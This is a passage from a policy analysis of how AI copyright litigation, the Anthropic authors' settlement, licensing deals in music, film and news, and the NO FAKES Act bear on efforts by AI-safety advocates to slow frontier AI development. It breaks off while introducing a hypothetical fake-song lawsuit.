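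Even so, authors had a clearer idea of their share than the musicians who asked what they would get from the record labels' AI settlements. But the largest payments go to companies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) counted 14,087 titles for the publisher Bloomsbury, whose share is about $21 million. Most authors have one or a few titles in the settlement.

The settlement protects Anthropic only from claims over its past conduct. Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Anthropic’s Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) that authors can still sue if Anthropic's models generate infringing text. They can also sue over new copying, but Anthropic would cite Alsup's ruling that training is fair use. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling, and because the parties settled, no appeals court will review it in this case.

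Anthropic states in the settlement agreement that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Many news reports, such as the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), describe the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books. If Anthropic's statement is true, the company paid $1.5 billion for downloading and keeping books that its products didn't depend on, and it lost very little by destroying the files.

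### A debt that the stock offering brought forward

Anthropic held its initial public offering in November 2026. Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software, reported in *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) that the offering had made the last installment due within 30 days. The settlement agreement confirms this, since it required Anthropic to pay the final $450 million by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of closing an initial public offering that brought it at least $10 billion, if the offering came after it had paid the previous installment.

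Anthropic paid that installment on August 19. The offering raised about $81 billion. The company needed only an eighth of that to reach the threshold, so existing shareholders could have sold most of the shares without changing the result. Trading began on November 19, so the money is due around the third week of December. It is unclear whether Anthropic has already paid it.

For a few months, authors had a small financial reason to want the offering to succeed, because it would bring them about $930 per book roughly nine months early. They no longer have that reason. Under the agreement, the fund is "the total extent of Anthropic's monetary obligation" to them, and they received no shares or royalties. Their payment would be the same if Anthropic's sales doubled or if a safety law cut those sales in half.

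The settlement therefore gives authors money they are owed but no continuing stake in Anthropic. This is good for safety advocates, because a novelist who has been paid can support strict safety tests without losing money. Safety advocates have more to fear from voluntary licenses that pay creators a share of an AI product's sales.

But the settlement also gave safety advocates nothing. It was a separate deal that met part of the authors' demand and left safety rules unchanged. It didn't break up an alliance, because the authors had sued for their own reasons and had made no safety demands to give up. Their copyright campaign also continues, since the Authors Guild is still suing OpenAI.

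### What $1.5 billion means to Anthropic

Lawsuits could slow AI development by taking money that developers would otherwise spend on chips and researchers. Anthropic's accounts offer a rough test of this. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its figures from the company's securities filing. The cash figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI risk. The 2025 revenue figure comes from a November 2026 Fortune report.

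| Anthropic's finances | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 107% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | 8.8% |
| Money on hand, October 2026 | About $131 billion | 1.1% |
| Purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.17% |

Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter, or about $184 million a day over 92 days. At that rate, it took in the full amount of the settlement in a little over eight days. The settlement equals $1 for every $597 of Anthropic's commitments, which are mostly for computing.

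Some of these comparisons understate the settlement's burden on Anthropic. Revenue isn't profit, and ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported another net loss. The commitments in the last row cover many years, so the settlement looks smaller beside them than it would beside a single year's spending. Anthropic was also much smaller when it agreed to the settlement, and $1.5 billion was then more than a full quarter's revenue.

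That last point is the best evidence that the suit hurt Anthropic. Yet a year later its quarterly revenue was twelve times higher. Nobody can check whether it would have grown faster with the extra money, but there is no sign of a slowdown large enough to matter for safety. Lawsuits also take years, and a fixed penalty becomes easier to pay every quarter for a company growing this fast.

Lawsuits might instead slow AI by frightening investors. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, a post on ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), a blog about AI copyright suits. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares.

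### The OpenAI litigation

The most important American case still open is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training AI on copyrighted works was fair use.

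OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers reply that the companies copied without a license and built products that compete with the originals. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court.

Creators and rights holders mostly support the plaintiffs. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds filed together in support of them, as did the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association, and the News/Media Alliance also supported them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists librarians, trade groups, law professors and the US government among the filers whom OpenAI quotes in favor of fair use. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has worked on training data and safety, filed a brief without declaring a side. It is unclear whether any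 of the larger safety groups filed one.

Stein could also split the question, as Alsup did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training the models was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI might have to change how ChatGPT answers questions about the news, but not how it trains models.

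For anyone who hopes to slow AI, the crucial disagreement is about licensing. The law professor Matthew Sag, whom OpenAI quotes, supports neither party but considers training highly transformative. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible, while the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licenses already exist.

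If Stein rejects fair use, the effect on AI development will depend on how easily developers can buy licenses. If Sag is right about licensing, developers would lose lawful access to much of the web, which would significantly slow AI development. If the Copyright Alliance is right, they would pay the owners and continue. A safety advocate who wants a slowdown therefore has to hope that the rights holders win the case but are wrong about licensing.

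Other cases are less advanced or less visible. When Anthropic settled with the authors, music publishers were also suing it over song lyrics, and Reddit over its users' posts. *Advisory Proposals*, an anonymous May 2026 digest of AI lawsuits, listed the science publisher Elsevier's suit against Meta as pending. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) reports that more suits followed that month. Congress could legislate on fair use before the courts decide these cases, and a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would favor copyright owners.

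### Which remedies could constrain training

The news publishers in the OpenAI litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the usual minimum of $750 per work in statutory damages, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe $8.1 billion, and at the maximum for willful infringement they would owe $1.62 trillion. Their real exposure is probably far lower. Stein has already narrowed some of the claims, and US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so a court might count a newspaper issue once instead of counting every article in it.

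Plaintiffs have little reason to insist on an award large enough to stop a developer, such as a trillion dollars, because a bankrupt company can't pay. Anthropic settled for about 2% of the maximum $72 billion the class could have won. The lawyers served their clients well, since the clients wanted money and had never asked for Anthropic to close. A safety advocate who relies on someone else's lawsuit has to accept that the plaintiffs decide when it ends.

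An injunction, a court order to stop an activity, would constrain training more directly. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, plaintiffs have had to show that money would not be an adequate remedy and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. That was a patent case, but courts also apply its test to copyright. The Copyright Alliance's argument about licensing would make it harder to prove that money is inadequate, because owners who sell licenses evidently accept money for the use of their work. To show harm to the public interest, OpenAI would point to the many people who rely on ChatGPT.

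Judges can also order a company to destroy infringing copies. The Times asked in its 2023 complaint for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. This remedy comes closest to the disgorgement that Karla Ortiz wants. Before ordering a model destroyed, a judge would have to decide that it is a copy of the works or a means of reproducing them, which developers dispute.

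Even a destruction order might come too late. Three years after the Times sued, Stein had not ruled on fair use, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra. An order that covered only the models of 2023 would delete software that few people still use. To extend it to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained partly on text generated by its earlier models, the plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge that the infringement carries over from one model to the next. If they succeeded, the order could reach almost everything the company sells, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to offer them a large settlement.

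### Ways around an adverse ruling

Developers can replace disputed data by buying and scanning printed books, as Anthropic seems to have done for Claude Opus 5, and Alsup found such scanning to be fair use. They can also license archives, use works that are out of copyright, or generate text with models they already have. How well a frontier model would perform without the open web is uncertain. It might know less about current events and popular culture, but those subjects have little to do with finding flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen.

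Copyright has a deeper weakness as a safety tool, because a developer's legal exposure depends on how much protected work it copied rather than on whether its model can do dangerous things. A company that trained an image generator on millions of paintings could owe artists a fortune, even though the generator couldn't design a virus. A company that trained a biology model only on government data and openly licensed research papers would owe novelists and illustrators nothing, even if that model could design one.

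Developers could also try to avoid copyright liability by training abroad. Japan and Singapore, for example, have broad exceptions for machine analysis of copyrighted works. A developer could probably sell a model trained there in the United States, unless an American court decided that the model itself contains copies. Moving would be slow and expensive for a company with long leases on American data centers, but threatening to move is useful in lobbying, as OpenAI's reported stance in Australia suggests.

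Rich companies can afford these costs more easily than poor ones. Ross Intelligence, the startup that lost to Thomson Reuters, had stopped operating in early 2021 and blamed the lawsuit. Copyright litigation did put that AI company out of business, but its search tool posed no risk to human life. Anthropic, a frontier developer, survived a claim that could have destroyed it.

If licensing becomes compulsory in practice, firms with $100 billion in the bank will outbid universities and startups for the best archives. Some safety advocates might not mind, since a government can inspect five developers more easily than 50. Others, like many creators, worry about a few companies holding so much power. A copyright victory that left only the largest developers in the market would be a poor result for them.

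### What the suits have revealed

Lawsuits have exposed facts about training data that no transparency law has. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, so a plaintiff can see a developer's internal records. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented the authors, says in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the suit first revealed Anthropic's use of pirate sites. Suno's admission about its training data also came in court filings.

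The settlement gave authors something like the search tool they have wanted from legislators. They can check on the official settlement website whether a book is on the list. But the list covers only eligible books from the two pirate collections, and a novelist whose book isn't on it still doesn't know whether Anthropic bought a copy, scanned it and trained on it.

Safety advocates learn much less from these cases. Discovery covers documents that bear on the dispute, and a judge is unlikely to make a developer show a publisher its tests of its models for biological weapons risks. Courts also keep many documents confidential. In *Bartz*, the parties settled about three months before the trial, where witnesses would have had to explain in public how Anthropic chose and handled its data.

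The suits do discipline developers to some extent. Anthropic had to certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it had destroyed the pirated files, and other developers now know that downloading books from pirate sites can cost $3,000 a title. But the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from describing their training data publicly.

### Whether safety advocates should back the suits

It is unclear how many safety advocates see copyright suits as a way to slow AI, but there is a fair case for using them that way. Copyright is already law, so no governor has to sign a new bill. Judges can order remedies that legislators have been unwilling to consider, including the destruction of a model. Authors and publishers also pay for the litigation. A safety group could support them with an amicus brief at little cost, and might earn some goodwill for the next safety bill.

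The case against copyright suits as a way to slow AI development is stronger. The largest payment so far, made by Anthropic, equals about eight days of the company's current revenue, and plaintiffs are most likely to trade away the harsher remedies for money. Campaigners who want a slowdown have reason to prefer other tools. Team Human's organizers, for example, propose to track specialized chips, which are physical objects made by a few companies and are harder to copy, move or replace than text.

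Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests why the company would rather pay than slow down. He concluded that it won't slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too, and that its business plan depends on AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. A company that believes this will treat a copyright bill as a cost of competing, at least while the bill is around 1% of its cash.

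Safety advocates could ask the plaintiffs in the next settlement to demand something besides money, such as a right for outside evaluators to search the training data for test questions. Publishers might agree if they lost nothing by it. But lawyers for a class have to act in the interest of its members, and a search for test questions is worth very little to a novelist. If OpenAI offered another $100 per book to drop the clause, the lawyers would probably have to accept.

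## Licensing deals in music, film and news

Once Anthropic pays its last installment, it will owe the authors in *Bartz* nothing more. A license, by contrast, lets an AI company keep using the owner's catalog, and the payment terms affect how much the owner cares what happens to that company afterward. Daniel Kwan of the Creators Coalition on AI predicted that creators' campaigns would lose their energy once executives had solved the copyright problem. Record labels, a film studio and news publishers have since signed enough deals to test part of that prediction.

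### How payment terms change an owner's interests

AI companies have paid, or promised to pay, rights holders in four main ways.

| Payment | Example | Does the owner gain if the AI company grows faster? | Does the owner gain from strict enforcement against its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fee | Compensation for past copying | No | Only if it hopes to sell licenses to them |
| Annual payment | Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year | Hardly, until renewal | Yes, because rivals that can't copy for free may buy licenses |
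| Share of revenue, or a fee per use | Prorata promises publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work | Yes | Yes, because it can sell more licenses and its licensee faces fewer unlicensed competitors |
| Shares, or warrants to buy them | Disney's 2025 agreement with OpenAI | Yes, and possibly by a lot | Usually, unless the same ruling also costs the company it has invested in |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law delays a product and the developer's annual sales fall from $1 billion to $800 million. A rights holder who has already received a one-time fee loses nothing, and a publisher paid a fixed $50 million a year loses nothing until the contract ends. A label that receives 5% of sales gets $40 million instead of $50 million. Warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, are even more sensitive. If that price is $100 and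 the shares are worth $120, the holder of a million warrants can make $20 million by using them. If the law lowers the share price by a fifth, to $96, using them would make nothing.

A revenue share or a warrant can therefore give an owner a financial reason to dislike a safety law, if the law applies to the company that pays. An annual fee gives only a weak reason. But almost any owner who hopes to sell another license has a reason to keep fighting over copyright, since developers have much less need to buy licenses if courts decide that training is fair use.

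### The record labels, Suno and Udio

Universal, Warner and Sony, the three major record companies, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. In their complaints, they said Suno produced 29 results that evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" when asked for energetic 1950s rock and roll. They accused the two companies of "replacing the work of human artists" with machine-made sound that shrank the pool of royalties.

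Two of the three labels then made deals. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed platform with it. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Suno acquired Songkick, a Warner business, as part of its deal. The companies have not disclosed the sums. Sony had settled with neither generator by July 2026.

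Udio's licensed service, reportedly called Starstruck, will let fans make covers, remixes and new tracks from the recordings of artists who opt in. The rights holders will reportedly own the results. If so, Universal will own AI-generated music of the kind it sued over, and will gain if fans make a lot of it.

In September, Boisvert (2026) reported in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno was training on licensed music under its partnership with Warner. Nine days later, Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno over another 60,202 recordings, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models,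 called v6, on unlicensed music.

The original suit covered 560 recordings, so Suno risked $84 million in damages at the maximum of $150,000 per recording for willful infringement. The second suit could add about $9 billion, though courts seldom award the maximum on that scale. On October 30, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge decides whether fair use applies in the first (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)).

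Warner, which has licensed its catalog to Suno, is not a plaintiff in the second suit. Universal, which is suing Suno, has licensed its catalog only to Suno's competitor Udio. A victory would help Udio, which gives Universal another reason to continue the case. That can't have been its original motive, because it sued Suno more than a year before it made its deal with Udio.

Sony has filed a second suit in New York against an AI music company, after a judge refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The defendant is probably Udio, since the labels sued it in their original New York case.

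### The musicians' union against the labels

The American Federation of Musicians, which represents 70,000 musicians in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026. It amended the suit on July 24 to name Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Recording, another Warner label. The union says the companies licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the people who played on them.

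The case depends on a clause in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's contract with the major labels. If a label uses a recording for "a purpose not covered by this Agreement," it must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the relevant AFM agreement if they had made the recording for that purpose. For example, if a studio puts an old record in a film, the session players receive what they would have earned under the union's film agreement. Versions of this "new use" clause go back to the 1940s, and the present one covers recordings made since January 1954.

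The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) argues in its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* that AI training is plainly a new use. Universal answers that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision." On this reading, the clause applies only where another AFM agreement already sets a rate, and none does for training a song generator.

Universal has a serious argument about payment, because the clause bases the amount on a payment in another agreement and doesn't cover cases where there isn't one. For some other uses, such as video games, the contract gives musicians a percentage of the licensing revenue, so the two sides knew how to write a revenue share when they wanted one. The union's best reply is that musicians bargained for protection against unforeseen uses, and the clause would help them little if it covered only uses the union had already priced.

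In this dispute, creators are also demanding training-data transparency from rights holders. Under the contract, a label must tell the union which recordings it has licensed for a new use, who played on them, when, and who bought the license. The AFM says Universal and Warner have refused. A session guitarist therefore can't find out from a record label whether a particular performance went into a model, the same difficulty a novelist has with OpenAI.

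The union quotes the labels' own argument to the court in 2024 that AI output would dilute artists' royalties. The complaint also cites the streaming service Deezer, which now receives almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44% of its uploads. Yet Universal described its Udio settlement as part of a commitment to do right by its artists and songwriters, and Warner's chief executive called the Suno deal a victory that "benefits everyone." Warner accuses the union of suing to gain an advantage in contract negotiations. That may well be true, but the union's claim could still be sound.

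Judge Edgardo Ramos let both companies ask him to dismiss the case, with the last briefs due on September 11. It is unclear whether he has ruled.

On October 20 the American Federation of Musicians launched a campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid," two weeks before its negotiations with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume. The union's campaign website, *Human Made Human Paid*, features the jazz musicians Ron Carter and Samara Joy and the composer Jason Robert Brown. The union wants musicians to be able to approve or refuse AI training on their performances, and to get credit and payment if they agree. Its president, Tino Gagliardi, said the labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry" while leaving out working musicians (Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid*). The outcome of the talks is unclear.

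The artists' rights blog The Trichordist sees the dispute as one about authority as well as royalties. Its *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) asks whether a recording's copyright owner can bargain away interests that belong to the performer. A musician who doesn't want to train a competitor at any price would value a right to refuse more than a larger payment.

Featured artists and songwriters have similar complaints. In June 2026 a coalition of 31 groups from North America, Europe and Australasia published an open letter to record companies, music publishers and AI companies. The groups included the Music Artists Coalition, the Black Music Action Coalition and Britain's Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers. According to the summary of the letter in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026), artists under contract were receiving letters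 that would opt them into AI uses unless they objected, while new artists were finding broad AI clauses in contracts they couldn't negotiate.

The groups asked companies to commit publicly to three rules: no default opt-ins, no forced AI clauses, and no use of an artist's work, voice or likeness without meaningful consent, fair pay and transparency. They also want contracts to state what percentage the creator, the label and the AI company each receive, and how an artist can withdraw consent.

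Music companies in Britain joined the campaign against a government plan that would have treated silence as permission to train AI. If the letter is accurate, some music companies now treat their artists' silence the same way. The letter and the AFM's campaign are about consent, credit, money and information. Neither includes a demand for safety testing, and the AFM says on its website that it is "not here to fight technology."

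### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

In film, Disney came closest to acquiring a financial stake in a frontier developer. On December 11, 2025, Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let users of OpenAI's video generator Sora make short videos with more than 200 of Disney's characters, including Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants to buy more shares, use OpenAI's software in new products and give ChatGPT to its employees.

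The license did not cover any actor's face or voice, so Disney avoided a direct fight with performers over digital replicas. Disney's announcement did not mention paying the artists who designed and drew the characters.

The law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that the agreement was a kind of "revenue-sharing." OpenAI had not worked out how to make money from Sora, and shares would give Disney part of any profit Sora eventually made. Disney would also have gained from the profits of OpenAI's other products, because its stake would have been in the whole company. A safety law that slowed OpenAI's language models would therefore have reduced the value of Disney's stake, even if it did not affect videos of Disney characters.

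The arrangement lasted a little over three months. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI was to pay for the license entirely in warrants. The agreement still depended on a final contract and board approval when Disney announced it, and it is unclear whether Disney ever bought any shares or received any warrants.

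Throughout, Disney was suing another AI company, the image generator Midjourney. Disney and the film studio Universal (separate from Universal Music) had sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. In August 2026 the studios were still resisting Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The next month a judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the images and video used to train five generations of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)), though illustrators whose work is in that collection can't search it.

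*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney wants the studios to reveal how they use AI internally. The judge had limited disclosure to images and video meant for consumers. Midjourney argues that private storyboarding tools might show that the studios also train AI on other people's work without permission. This is speculation so far, but a studio that trained such a tool would have conflicting interests in the fair use question.

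The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, said they only wanted Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, and were not trying to stop AI technology or even close the company, according to *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026). Disney's agreement with OpenAI is consistent with that, since OpenAI asked for permission, while Disney's objection to Midjourney was that it had used Darth Vader without permission.

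### News publishers that sue and sign

News publishers have made more deals than labels or studios, and more of the payment amounts are public. By the end of May 2026, Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication, had listed 23 legal actions and 41 deals, some of which covered many publishers at once. The biggest disclosed payments go to large companies.

| Publisher | Deal | Reported payment | Company it sued |
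|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Perplexity, October 2024 |
| News Corp | Meta, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Same suit |
| The New York Times | Amazon, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | OpenAI and Microsoft, December 2023; Perplexity, December 2025 |
| The Guardian | OpenAI, February 2025 | Undisclosed | Cohere, February 2025 |
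| CNN | Meta, December 2025 | Undisclosed | Perplexity, May 2026 |

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, could receive about $100 million a year while its two deals overlap. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered most news organizations between $1 million and $5 million a year.

Some newer deals tie payment to use. In March 2026, Reach, which owns Britain's Daily Mirror and Daily Express, agreed to let Amazon use its articles in Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant. Reach's chief executive told staff that Amazon would pay according to usage instead of "one flat fee for universal access." The News/Media Alliance arranged an optional licensing scheme for its 2,200 members with the image company Bria. The scheme pays members according to how often Bria's product uses their work. These publishers gain directly when more people use the AI products.

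Other publishers receive services or support. OpenAI agreed to fund four new local newsrooms for Axios and to give Axios staff ChatGPT. Google's December 2025 payments to publishers do not include a license. Press Gazette compares them with an earlier Google program that distributed at least $1 billion and that many people saw as a way to win goodwill. If a developer wanted publishers to stop lobbying against it, such arrangements would be a sensible way to pay them.

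Many publishers sue one AI company while licensing their work to another. According to Press Gazette, The Guardian sued the Canadian developer Cohere on February 13, 2025, and reached a deal with OpenAI the next day. CNN tried to license its work to Perplexity, an AI search company, before suing it, and said afterward that "there is no free option." The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI for nine months before suing. For these publishers, a lawsuit is partly a way to bargain over price.

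Even a publisher that wants a model destroyed may not oppose AI companies as such. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and demanded that it destroy the models that use Folha's work. In December, Folha joined Google's paid program.

The vast majority of news publishers can afford neither formal licensing deals nor lawsuits, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and the Reuters Institute says AI companies have not offered deals to independent and smaller publishers. Some publishers have begun to bargain together, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. One coalition, SPUR, has more than 80 members and has proposed a standard for tracking how AI agents use publishers' articles, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026). A small newspaper with no licensing deal has more reason than News Corp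 to want a law that makes developers pay all rights holders.

Book publishers have such deals too. Press Gazette lists one between Microsoft and Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis.

### Whether licensed owners leave campaigns for regulation

Rights holders have mostly continued to call publicly for stricter copyright rules after signing licenses. If Kwan's prediction applied to them, they would have stopped once they signed.

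| Owner | Position before signing | Position after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Music | Sued Suno and Udio | Licensed Udio, sued Suno again and says it is leading the push for legislation |
| Warner Music | Sued Suno and Udio | Licensed both and did not join the second suit against Suno |
| Disney | Sued Midjourney | Made its agreement with OpenAI and continued the suit |
| Condé Nast | Asked Congress for "immediate action" on AI and copyright | Licensed OpenAI, promised to keep fighting in Washington and sued Cohere |
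| The New York Times | Sued OpenAI and Microsoft | Licensed Amazon, sued Perplexity and joined SPUR |

Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker and Vogue, is a clear counterexample to the prediction. In January 2024 its chief executive, Roger Lynch, warned Congress that many media companies could fail before the courts resolved their claims. When he announced the OpenAI deal that August, he told staff that the company would continue "what we started in Washington" until every AI company took publishers' rights seriously. Six months later it sued Cohere. Lynch had exempted OpenAI from his criticism, though, and praised it for already taking those rights seriously.

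Universal's claim should be treated with more caution because the company was defending itself against the musicians' union. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that Universal was "leading the charge for legislation" to protect artists while licensing responsible AI companies and suing "bad actors." Universal would want to say this whether or not it had lobbied hard. But the RIAA, the record companies' trade association, has kept campaigning since the deals. It joined "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026, two months after Warner's settlements, and supported the news publishers against OpenAI that autumn. The RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association also backed Thomson Reuters in the Ross case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026).

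Warner fits the prediction best, though the evidence is weak. Warner has licensed its recordings to Suno and would have little basis to sue over the same use, so its absence from the second suit doesn't show that it has lost interest in legislation. The MPA's absence from the January campaign may also support the prediction, but Disney was the only member studio that had announced a Sora deal.

Rights holders will probably stop criticizing the AI companies that pay them and keep pressing the ones that don't. They have a financial reason to keep pressing, because a law requiring payment would raise the price of their catalogs and make their licensees' competitors bear the same costs.

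Licensing deals don't show whether rights holders support safety rules. No label, studio or publisher was a named backer of SB 1047, so rights holders could not have abandoned that campaign. News Corp can want every developer to pay for its articles without caring whether any of them tests for biological weapons risks. Meta owes it the same annual fee whether or not Meta runs those tests. A disaster that bankrupted Meta would end the payments, but a three-year contract gives News Corp little reason to campaign against a remote disaster.

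In its agreement with Disney, OpenAI promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful content. These safety terms protect children, and they protect Disney from having its characters used in pornographic videos. They don't require OpenAI to test whether its models could help someone attack a power grid or could resist human control.

The music deals are also less of a threat to safety advocates than another agreement like Disney's would be. Suno and Udio make songs, while laws such as SB 53 apply to developers of the largest general-purpose models, so Universal could earn a lot from Udio and lose nothing if California tightened its rules on OpenAI. Disney's agreement would have given a powerful Hollywood lobby a stake in a frontier developer's growth. It is unclear whether any rights holder with a licensing deal has lobbied against a safety law.

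The AFM says its members have so far received nothing from the Suno and Udio deals, so a safety law would not currently cost them any license income. If the union wins a percentage of the labels' AI revenue, its members will have the same interest in Udio's growth as Universal has, which a fixed payment for each recording would not give them. Safety advocates who want musicians as allies therefore have a small reason to care which kind of payment the union gets, especially if labels later license their catalogs to frontier developers.

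## The NO FAKES Act and its backing from AI and platform companies

The NO FAKES Act (S. 4591, short for "Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe") would give every person a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The American Federation of Musicians, Universal and Warner all endorsed it in May 2026, about two weeks before the union sued both companies over their AI licenses. The Authors Guild also endorsed it, as did OpenAI, which the guild is suing. Performers want this right badly and frontier developers would give up little by accepting it, so the bill is a natural basis for a separate deal between them.

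### From Tennessee to a fourth federal draft

In 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which gave people a right in their voice and visual likeness and protected record labels that had contracts with recording artists. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the federal bill draws on the Tennessee law and has a similar provision for labels.

The federal effort slightly predates the ELVIS Act, though. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists four versions: a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The draft came out the year actors went on strike. According to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators accused the studios that year of wanting to use actors' digital likenesses forever, which the studios denied.

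OpenAI, Disney and the MPA supported the Senate bill when its sponsors first introduced it, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026), so later concessions can't explain their support. By 2025, the bill limited licenses to ten years and included a system for removing replicas from online services, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*.

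The sponsors' three main changes in 2026 were a way to contest a removal, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for streaming music services (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The streaming fixes most clearly shifted companies' positions. The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, said the fixes provided "certainty and clarity", though it still wanted other problems resolved.

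Spotify's support is weaker than the record labels suggest. RIAA (2026) listed Spotify as an endorser of the bill, but the bill's sponsors left it off their own list. In its statement, Spotify supports "a federal standard" and adds that there is "still work to do."

### The right and its licenses

The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. The definition covers performances that never happened and real ones that have been fundamentally altered, but excludes ordinary remixing and remastering by the copyright owner.

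During a person's lifetime nobody else can own the right, even through bankruptcy, but the person can license it. A license needs a signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, and it can last at most ten years. A license for someone under 18 can last at most five years, ends when they turn 18, and needs a court's approval. None of these limits applies to a license governed by a union contract that deals with digital replicas, so SAG-AFTRA could still negotiate its own terms with the studios.

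A new singer with no bargaining power gets less protection than the ten-year limit suggests. A label could still ask for a license to the singer's voice in a recording contract, as long as the contract described the uses. In June 2026, the coalition of artists' groups objected to similar AI clauses that new artists couldn't refuse.

After a person dies, the heirs hold the right for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they have kept using the voice or likeness in public. In the committee's version, having an old recording on sale counts as use, so the heirs of a singer whose albums are still on streaming services could renew without doing anything new.

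### From a fake song to a lawsuit

In 2023 an anonymous songwriter used AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices in "Heart on My Sleeve," which drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. Suppose a fan made a similar song with a general-purpose music generator and uploaded it to YouTube after the NO FAKES Act became law.

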